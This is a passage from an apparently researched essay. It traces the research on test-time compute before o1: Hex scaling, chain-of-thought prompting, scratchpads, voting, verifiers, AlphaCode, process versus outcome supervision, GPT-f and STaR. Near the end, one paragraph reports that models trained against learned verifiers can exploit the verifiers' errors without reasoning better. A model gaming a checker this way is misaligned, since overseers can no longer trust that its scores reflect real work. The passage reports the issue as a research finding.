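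Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference from Hex. They suggest it may come from the type of game or the design of the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also warn that different training settings could change the slopes, so the slopes' values are less reliable than the finding that the lines are straight.

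Jones's exchange rate between training and search has been less fully replicated. In a supplementary experiment on Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained networks a fixed amount of test-time compute, so small networks could search up to about a hundred times as many nodes as large ones. Larger networks still tended to win, until they were so large that the fixed compute allowed too little search. Neumann and Gros think this pattern may be related to Jones's trade-off, but they did not measure how much training a tenfold increase in search replaces.

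Later work has measured only the benefit of search. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, found that extra simulations also strengthen two-player game programs trained by a newer method. It is therefore well established across games that more search improves play, but the figure of 15 still comes only from Hex.

The difference in slopes matters a great deal when someone applies one game's figure to another. Brown's rounded ratings put AlphaGo Zero 2,200 points above its own network without search. At the Hex slope, closing that gap through training takes 2,200 / 500 = 4.4 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 25,000 times as much, which is within about a factor of four of the estimate of 100,000. At the slope Neumann and Gros found, it takes ten orders of magnitude more, or ten billion times as much.

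The Hex figure should not be preferred just because it gives a more believable answer. An Elo difference reflects the odds of winning a whole game, and the effect of slightly better moves on those odds depends on the game. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, so a small advantage has many chances to accumulate, while a game of 9×9 Hex can last at most 81 moves. Jones also measured the slope for programs that searched 64 nodes per move, whereas the Go network in the comparison used no search.

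### Who knew, and what they could infer

In the acknowledgements, Jones thanks Jared Kaplan, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano for their input. Kaplan was first author on the 2020 paper that popularized scaling laws for language models, and cofounded Anthropic in 2021. Leike had recently joined OpenAI, and Christiano had left it earlier that year. So at least a few people in or near the leading laboratories probably knew about the trade between training and thinking time more than three years before o1. Their input doesn't show that they expected the trade to work in language, and they might have thought of it mainly as a question about games.

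An outsider who read the paper in 2022 could find an exchange rate between training and test-time compute measured across many levels of training, whereas the Go and poker results allowed only an extrapolation from two programs. If that rate applied unchanged to language models, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would be equivalent to about 50 times as much training. This would have been a reasonable first guess at the size of the gain, but with a very wide margin of error, because the slopes vary so much even between Hex and Connect Four, which are both simple games. A trade of that size is also slightly beyond the range that Epoch AI gives for tree search.

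The guess depended on finding a way to use the compute. Games have legal moves and a clear winner. Like the earlier work on games, the paper did not identify an equivalent for language or indicate when somebody might find one. It was evidence that thinking longer would help a lot if a language model could do it productively, but only experiments on language could show that a model could.

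## Language models that write out their steps

The Hex experiment left open how a language model could use extra test-time compute. The simplest way is to have the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers were trying this years before ChatGPT.

### Explanations for algebra problems

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, a written explanation that leads to the answer. They trained a small neural network from scratch to write a rationale and then pick one of five options. While writing, the network could use 22 built-in operations, such as multiplication, to calculate the numbers.

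Ling and colleagues' model chose the correct answer on 36.4% of the test problems, mostly ones that took only one or two operations. Three standard networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about the same as guessing. These networks also wrote rationales but lacked the built-in operations, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the value of writing out steps. However, Ling and colleagues report that their method failed without rationales, because there were too many possible calculations to search through.

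This would have given a forecaster in 2017 little encouragement, because the method needed 100,000 explanations written by people and scored 16 points above guessing.

### What GPT-3's users noticed

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. That July, some users found that it did arithmetic better in a dialogue where a character worked through the steps. The essayist Gwern's "inner monologue (AI)" directory lists two Twitter posts from July 17 and several screenshots from the forum 4chan, where people got this improvement by talking to fictional characters.

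Later tests confirmed these anecdotes. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations. The model solved 8.1% of them after seeing eight examples with bare answers, and 44.3% when the examples included worked steps. Hobbyists had therefore come across this improvement well over a year before researchers measured it in large models. It would be unreasonable to expect a well-read outsider to have followed those forums, but the episode shows how little anyone knew about what GPT-3 could do.

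### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues tested written steps on models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters. They called the space for these steps a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, a model would first write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the total, 86.

Some models received extra training on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, those with a scratchpad learned to add and made progress on nine- and ten-digit sums. Models that had to give the total immediately failed even at 1 billion parameters, the largest size in this test. A scratchpad also helped models evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model shown four examples from 8.8% to 20.1%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model given extra training from 31.8%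 to 50.7%.

Nye and colleagues tested whether worked steps help only because they are better training material. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. The earlier practice gave no significant benefit. The models had to write the steps at test time to benefit from them, so the result is evidence about test-time compute as well as training data.

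Models also needed enough practice to use a scratchpad well. Nye and colleagues asked the largest model to predict the output of real Python programs. After training on 374 programming tasks, it got 10.3% of the test tasks right by answering directly and only 5.1% by tracing the program line by line in a scratchpad. They then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and ran each one to obtain a correct trace. With this added data, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%. Adding traces from other sources raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

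The paper, from December 2021, suggested future work that is a strong precedent for o1's method. Nye and colleagues called it a "clear next step" to learn to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. This would apply an outcome reward to a chain of thought. But they also proposed reducing the reward as the model used more tokens. They expected training to produce useful steps, and did not expect the largest gains to come from much longer chains of thought.

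### Prompts instead of training

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, first published January 2022) showed that large models could write out their steps with no extra training. The method puts a few solved problems, each with its working, before the question. One test question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

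The main benchmark was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Eight worked examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. A version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%, and OpenAI's programming model Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model trained specifically for these problems, with a verifier that chose among its answers. On the algebra problems from 2017, PaLM reached 35.8% with four worked examples, about the same as the small network had reached with 100,000.

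Writing out the steps helped more on problems that needed several of them. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems but rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on the multi-step problems in MultiArith. The benefit also varied outside mathematics. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, but on a test of general common sense it gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six. Wei and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and increasing model size alone brings little improvement. Someone who applied this rule in 2022 would have expected uneven gains, much like those OpenAI reported for o1.

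In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt and instead added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its response, they used a second prompt to extract the answer. On MultiArith, the added sentence raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the same model solved 40.7% of the problems with the sentence and 10.4% without it. PaLM's gains were similar.

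The prompt's wording greatly affected accuracy. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. Some of the reported gains also came from how the prompts asked for an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt seems to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but rewording the request for a direct answer already gives 54.3%. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly change under the same comparison.

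Reynolds and McDonell had suggested a very similar prompt in 2021, without measuring it across a range of tasks. When Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, a standard benchmark, it scored 72.2%, so a sentence that anyone could have typed had raised the score by more than 50 points. Wei and colleagues concluded more generally that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. This gave forecasters a reason to expect further large gains from existing models. The papers were also easy to find. By December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* described scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting as parts of one line of research.

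### Why writing helps

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes the output of the one below as its input, so the layers must run in order. A model with 100 layers takes 100 sequential steps to produce a token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a difficult proof. A longer question doesn't add steps, because each layer processes all the question's words in parallel.

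Writing does add steps, because each token the model writes goes back through all 100 layers. By the time the model has written 1,000 tokens, it has had

100 × 1,000 = 100,000

sequential steps in which later work can build on earlier results. A developer who wanted the same depth in a single pass would need a network with 100,000 layers. Nye and colleagues had already made the basic point in 2021, when they attributed the models' trouble with long calculations partly to their fixed number of layers.

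The tokens also have to carry useful results, because a conclusion from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. Wei and colleagues tested several alternatives to chain of thought on LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with ordinary examples, 14.3% with a chain of thought, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering. The dots gave the model more computation but couldn't carry its intermediate results, because every dot is the same. Writing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, which suggests that the benefit didn't come merely from reminding the model of relevant facts. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, because these problems were too hard to turn into an equation in one step.

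The count of 100,000 steps can still be misleading, because many long calculations have shortcuts. Adding 500 numbers one at a time takes 499 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes only nine rounds, which would easily fit into 100 layers. Written steps are necessary only for problems without such a shortcut.

Two theoretical papers from 2023 identified problems of this kind. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations as the problems get longer, unless the network grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps.

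Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that split into a few rounds of parallel work. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, it can also simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as a program that tracks which of five cups hides a ball. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The impossibility results in both papers assume standard conjectures from complexity theory.

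These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They came too late for a forecaster at the end of 2022, but by the end of 2023 they gave good reason to think that the short chains of the time used only a small part of what was possible, since harder problems can require much longer ones. Some of the written predictions before o1 relied on the informal version of this argument.

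### Larger models gained more

For forecasting, the most important result was how the benefit changed with the size of the model. Wei and colleagues reported these GSM8K scores:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
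| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which made their answers worse overall. Among large models, the benefit of writing out steps grew with size. Stronger backgammon programs had likewise tended to benefit more from rollouts.

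Before 2022, a researcher who had tried written steps only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters would usually have seen them lower scores. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted the later success by extrapolating from those models alone. Once the table was public, it suggested that the models of 2023 and 2024 would gain more from thinking at length than GPT-3 had, but not how much more. A gain in percentage points also has to shrink as scores approach 100%. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, PaLM's gain was already smaller at 540 billion parameters (14 points) than at 62 billion (18).

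Size was not the only factor. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained far more than LaMDA with 137 billion. Kojima and colleagues also compared three versions of the largest GPT-3 model on MultiArith, presumably all with 175 billion parameters. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the original version's score by 16 points, text-davinci-001's by 40 and text-davinci-002's by 61. OpenAI had trained the two later versions to follow instructions, but it had published too little about their training data for anyone to isolate the cause. Still, the comparison was weak evidence that further training could make written reasoning help a model much more, without making the model larger. o1 later demonstrated something close to this. The paper was about prompts, though, and the figures for the two earlier versions were in an appendix.

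### On or off

Prompted chains of thought were short. Wei and colleagues wrote examples with a few sentences of reasoning, and the ones they took from GSM8K had at most 60 tokens. Nye and colleagues allowed 512 tokens in their Python experiments. A 100-layer model performs 6,000 sequential steps over 60 tokens, compared with a million over a reasoning model's 10,000-token chain.

Prompting also offered no reliable way to make the chain longer and better. The model imitated the solutions people write and stopped when it reached something that looked like an answer. Kojima and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-002 sometimes continued past the right answer, adding an unnecessary step that changed it to a wrong one. The prompt didn't teach the model to check its work or abandon a bad approach, which o1 learned to do in training.

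Analysts in 2023 therefore treated chain of thought as a technique that was either on or off, which made the size of o1's gain hard to anticipate from the prompting results. Suppose that a direct answer takes 5 tokens and a chain takes 50. PaLM's 39-point improvement on GSM8K would then come from a tenfold increase in test-time compute, and the same gain from another tenfold increase would bring its score to 96%. But nobody had a prompt that would get 500 useful tokens out of PaLM on a grade-school problem, so nobody could test this extrapolation with a third data point. The available way to use ten times more compute was to have the model write many separate chains and choose among their answers.

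## Sampling many answers and checking them

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an operator who generates 10 or 100 answers must choose which to return. The operator can take the most common answer, or use a verifier, which is a program or trained model that judges whether an answer is correct. By the end of 2022, researchers had tested both approaches on mathematics and programming.

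### A verifier for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems that later papers used to test chain of thought. The OpenAI team first tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, here about 7,500 problems with written solutions. Larger models did better, and by extending the trend, the team estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems this way.

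They looked for something cheaper and built a verifier in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model briefly, so that it can write solutions. This model is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution right or wrong according to its final answer.
3. Train a second model to predict the probability that a given solution is right.

For each test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier rates highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, so the method improved performance roughly as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the two smaller models takes about seven times as much test-time compute as writing one solution with the larger model.

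Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggests that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

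A reader forecasting from this paper would have expected future systems to pair a language model with a separate verifier to check its answers. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that models like GPT-3 had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. Their method worked around this by choosing among finished solutions. The paper did not anticipate that a model could learn to correct its mistakes within a single chain of thought, as o1 did.

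### Taking a vote

Voting can select an answer without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM always chose the most likely token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of the sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

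Voting helps when correct chains agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of Codex. The gain was again larger for stronger models, at 3 points for the 20-billion-parameter UL2, 11 for LaMDA and 18 for PaLM. Most of the gain came from the first 5 or 10 chains.

Wang and colleagues suggested, as future work, using the winning answers as training data so that the model could do better in a single attempt. This would be a form of expert iteration, with voting as the slow procedure that finds better answers. It is a closer precedent for o1's method than voting itself.

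Three months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The best published score on MATH, a set of 12,000 middle and high school problems, had been 6.9%. The largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% with one attempt and 50.3% by voting among 64 attempts. The 62-billion-parameter model reached 43.4% by voting among 256 attempts, well above the single-attempt score of the model almost nine times its size.

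These gains also leveled off early. With 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, voting had reached 97% of the accuracy it would achieve with many more. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing. When the 62-billion-parameter model tried each problem 256 times, it reached the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of them. Some of those answers were right by luck, but after inspecting a sample by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still exceed 68% without them. The share of test problems for which the model produced a sound solution was therefore about 25 percentage points higher than the share that voting got right.

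The model's own probabilities were little help in finding correct solutions. When Lewkowycz and colleagues chose the solution to which the model gave the highest probability, accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 42.0% for voting under the same scoring rules. In mid-2022, this gap was good evidence that existing models could do much better if somebody found a way to select their best reasoning or make it more common.

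### Why voting levels off

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of answering a certain question correctly on each attempt. The chance that *n* independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 87% for 100 attempts and practically 100% for 1,000.

Now suppose that 10% of the attempts contain the same mistake and arrive at the same wrong answer. With 100 attempts, that answer will get about 10 votes and the correct one about two. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of the correct answer winning is at most

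e^(−n(√0.10 − √0.02)²),

or less than 5% for 100 votes. For 1,000 votes it is less than one in a trillion. More voting makes the failure more certain, even as the pool fills with correct answers.

By contrast, if the correct answer to an easier question comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among 40 attempts will almost always pick the correct one. With enough samples, voting solves nearly every problem on which the model's most common answer is correct, and almost no others. Its accuracy therefore levels off at the proportion of such problems in the test.

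A perfect verifier doesn't have this limit, because one correct answer among the samples is enough. With an imperfect verifier, a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong as problems get harder. For example, if a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model is right 2% of the time, the verifier will accept about two correct answers and one wrong one in 100 attempts. If the model is right only 0.02% of the time, it takes about 10,000 attempts to get two correct answers, and the verifier will also accept about 100 wrong ones. Gains from sampling can therefore continue over many attempts where a program can check the answers reliably, as in computer code or formal proofs, but they tend to stall elsewhere.

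### A million programs per problem

Programming contests have a nearly perfect verifier. Each problem includes a few example inputs with the correct outputs, and the judges also run submissions on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that used the examples to filter an enormous number of attempts.

AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. Running them on each problem's examples eliminated about 99%, which could still leave thousands. AlphaCode then ran the remaining programs on new inputs generated by another model and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of 10. This last stage is a kind of vote, since correct programs give the same outputs while incorrect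 ones can fail in many ways.

AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% of held-out problems when it wrote 1,000 programs for each, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Minerva's gains from voting had levelled off before 100 samples, while AlphaCode was still improving after 100,000. But the first two tenfold increases each added only about 5 points, and the last added 2.4. On the AIME, o1 would later gain about 30 points from a tenfold increase in test-time compute. The tests are too different for a precise comparison, but blind sampling clearly needed a lot of extra compute for each improvement.

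Li and colleagues also plotted the percentage of problems solved against training compute and against the compute used for sampling. In both charts, the percentage rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Larger models gained more from each increase in sampling. The paper called the choice between the two uses of compute an interesting trade-off. So in early 2022, an outsider could find two charts for a language model that looked much like the ones OpenAI published with o1. The main difference is that OpenAI's training chart covered only reinforcement learning.

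In simulated entries to 10 contests on Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, for an estimated rating of 1,238. OpenAI later reported ratings of 808 for GPT-4o and 1,258 for o1-preview. These estimates come from different contests and procedures, and AlphaCode was trained specifically on contest problems. Still, sampling and testing had brought a language model to roughly o1-preview's level in this one field two and a half years earlier. A forecaster who knew this should not have been surprised that more test-time compute could greatly improve a model's programming. It would have been harder to foresee that a general-purpose model could reach that level without writing a million programs.

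### Grading answers or grading steps

If verifiers were the bottleneck, training them better was an obvious goal. Cobbe and colleagues had trained theirs on final answers alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. The alternative is process supervision, which grades every step. The same choice arises in training the model that writes the solutions, so this research also provided evidence about how a reasoning model might be built.

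*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using the GSM8K dataset and a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, it trained on the step-by-step solutions people had written for the dataset.

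The two versions made a similar number of mistakes. Their final answers were wrong 23.5% and 22.3% of the time with voting, and 16.6% and 14.8% with a verifier trained on final answers. But the outcome version needed only a few tokens of human-provided information per problem, while the other needed hundreds. The outcome version also raised the accuracy of the model's single attempts from 45.7% to 63.6%.

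Even when the final answer was right, human raters found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the outcome model's solutions, compared with 11.4% for the model that had imitated people. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough. In one solution, the model correctly calculated that a character uses six face masks a day, stated that the character "goes out 6 face masks every day," and still reached the right total.

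Uesato and colleagues also trained a verifier on about 10,000 human judgments of individual steps, but it barely improved the final answers. The verifier trained only on final answers matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, more often than it matched its own training labels. They think that recognizing a correct step may have been easier for it than working out the answer. They caution that the match with human judgments might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

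Their best system solved 87.3% of the test problems. Thirteen months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% through fine-tuning alone, about 140,000 times as many as this system's generator had. The newer model had also had better pretraining, so sampling and verification don't explain the whole improvement. But the comparison shows that a forecast can be far off when it extends the trend for one method and ignores the others.

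By the end of 2022, readers had direct evidence that rewarding correct final answers could improve a language model's mathematics with little human labor. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback wherever results can be evaluated reliably and completely. This advice suggests using outcome rewards to train a future reasoning model in mathematics and code.

In May 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a contrary result from a much larger experiment at OpenAI, which used models based on GPT-4 and problems from the harder MATH dataset. People graded individual steps, stopping at the first error in most solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had used.

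To avoid wasting this effort on obvious mistakes, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed the graders solutions that the current verifier rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The verifier must have misrated at least one step in each of these. They retrained the verifier and repeated the process over 10 rounds. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

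The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution, so one doubtful step can lower the score sharply. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step scores 0.98^10, or 82%. If one of those steps drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%.

Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It outperformed both voting and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Lightman and colleagues also tried recent exams, from after GPT-4's pretraining data had been collected, with 100 solutions per question:

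| Exams | Majority vote | Verifier trained on final answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP calculus, chemistry and physics, and AMC combined | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (contest mathematics) only | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

Voting did worst on the contest problems, which is what the arithmetic predicts when the most common answer is often wrong.

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large verifier in place of human graders. Grading the steps again worked better than grading only the answers. They argue that this is compatible with the DeepMind result, because a small amount of step grading works about as well as a large amount of answer grading, and works better only as the number of step labels grows.

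All the solutions came from one fixed generator. Lightman and colleagues called training that generator by reinforcement learning "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out. An outsider in 2023 could therefore see that OpenAI had a strong verifier for mathematical reasoning and knew how it might use one to train a model. The obvious guess was that the reward would come from grading the individual steps of a solution.

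Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that guess was right, since the company did not disclose o1's rewards. But checking final answers was enough for DeepSeek to get similar results, and it reported that step-level reward models had not proved worthwhile. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a model trained against a learned verifier can exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise distinguishes learned verifiers, which a model can exploit, from programmatic checks. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions was an early warning, because reinforcement learning would exploit such errors much more than picking the best of 400 does.

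A careful reader at the end of 2023 therefore had good evidence for using verifiers to train a reasoning model, but conflicting evidence about what the verifiers should grade. OpenAI's study, which was more recent and much larger, supported grading individual steps.

### The curves of summer 2024

Shortly before o1's release, two papers measured more systematically what extra test-time compute could do for language models. Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage often followed the curve

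coverage ≈ e^(a × k^b),

where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are negative constants fitted to the data. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best result for any system with a single attempt was 43%. A curve of this form through the DeepSeek model's two figures implies 27% for five attempts, close to the 30% that Bradley Brown and colleagues measured. Those five attempts at all 300 problems cost $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% with one attempt each for $51.

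The paper also gave the clearest demonstration of the selection problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had 82.9% coverage on MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy when a vote or a trained verifier chose the answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. But coverage overstates what the models could do. A model with only 160 million parameters reached 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts, probably through many lucky guesses. Models from the same family solved no contest programming problems, where guessing is useless.

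In August 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues, showed that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how difficult the question is for the model. Choosing a strategy to suit each question was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and using a verifier to pick the best. With the same total computation, a smaller model with extra test-time compute could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time.

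Later work also suggests that the choice of strategy matters. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight models and found that none was always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen strategy and verifier, a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

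The two 2024 papers came out within about six weeks of o1, so they can't show that it was foreseeable at the end of 2022 or 2023. They measured the trade-off between model size and test-time compute for language much more precisely, but AlphaCode and Minerva had already shown that sampling could bring large gains, and that how far those gains continued with more samples depended on reliable checking.

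## Training models on their own successful reasoning

Generating many answers and choosing the best takes the same amount of computation for every question. A developer can make some of the benefit permanent by training the model on the answers that passed the check, so that its first attempt at later questions is more likely to be right. Researchers had developed this method, called expert iteration, for Hex and Go by 2017. In 2020, OpenAI applied it to a language model in a field where answers can be checked with certainty.

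### Proofs that a computer can check

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model with up to 774 million parameters in its main experiments. It writes proofs in Metamath, a formal language simple enough for a short program to verify every step. For each statement to prove, GPT-f suggests 32 possible steps. The verifier rejects the invalid ones, and each valid step either finishes part of the proof or leaves new statements to prove. A search procedure then picks the next statement to work on, up to 128 times per attempt.

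GPT-f first learned from proofs written by people. Polu and Sutskever then had it attempt the theorems in its training set and added the successful proofs to the training data. They also trained it to predict whether it would prove a given statement, and used these predictions to guide later searches. Two rounds of this raised the share of held-out theorems it proved from 42.6% to 47.2%. Most of the gain came from the better-guided search, since retraining on the new proofs alone raised the share only to 43.2%. With more search, the final system proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the previous best system. Polu and Sutskever thought this suggested that the prover could improve continuously by training on its own proofs.

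A Go program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, but a theorem prover given only statements far too hard for it never succeeds and so learns nothing. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, addressed this by supplying statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. They generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty in the proof language Lean. A model that was retrained between rounds of attempts proved six of the 800 hardest, though it had seen no example proofs at that level, while repeated attempts without retraining proved none.

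On theorems from Lean's main library, eight rounds of training raised the success rate of a single search from 56.3% to 62.6%. Using the same extra compute for more attempts helped less. By the last round, the model had written more than 90% of its training data. Rute recognized this kind of work in o1. But Polu and colleagues said their models could not link more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, so the results gave little sign of how well the method would work with long chains of thought.

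### The Self-Taught Reasoner

Ordinary language has no proof checker, but a set of questions with known answers can partly replace one. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this to build a loop that they called the Self-Taught Reasoner:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right.
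3. If the answer is wrong, reveal the correct one as a hint and ask for another rationale. Keep this rationale if it reaches the correct answer, but remove the hint, as if the model had managed without it.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

The paper came out in March 2022, two months after the first chain-of-thought prompting results. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and which anyone could download. One of the tests was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices each.

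| Method, using GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and had learned from answers alone. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

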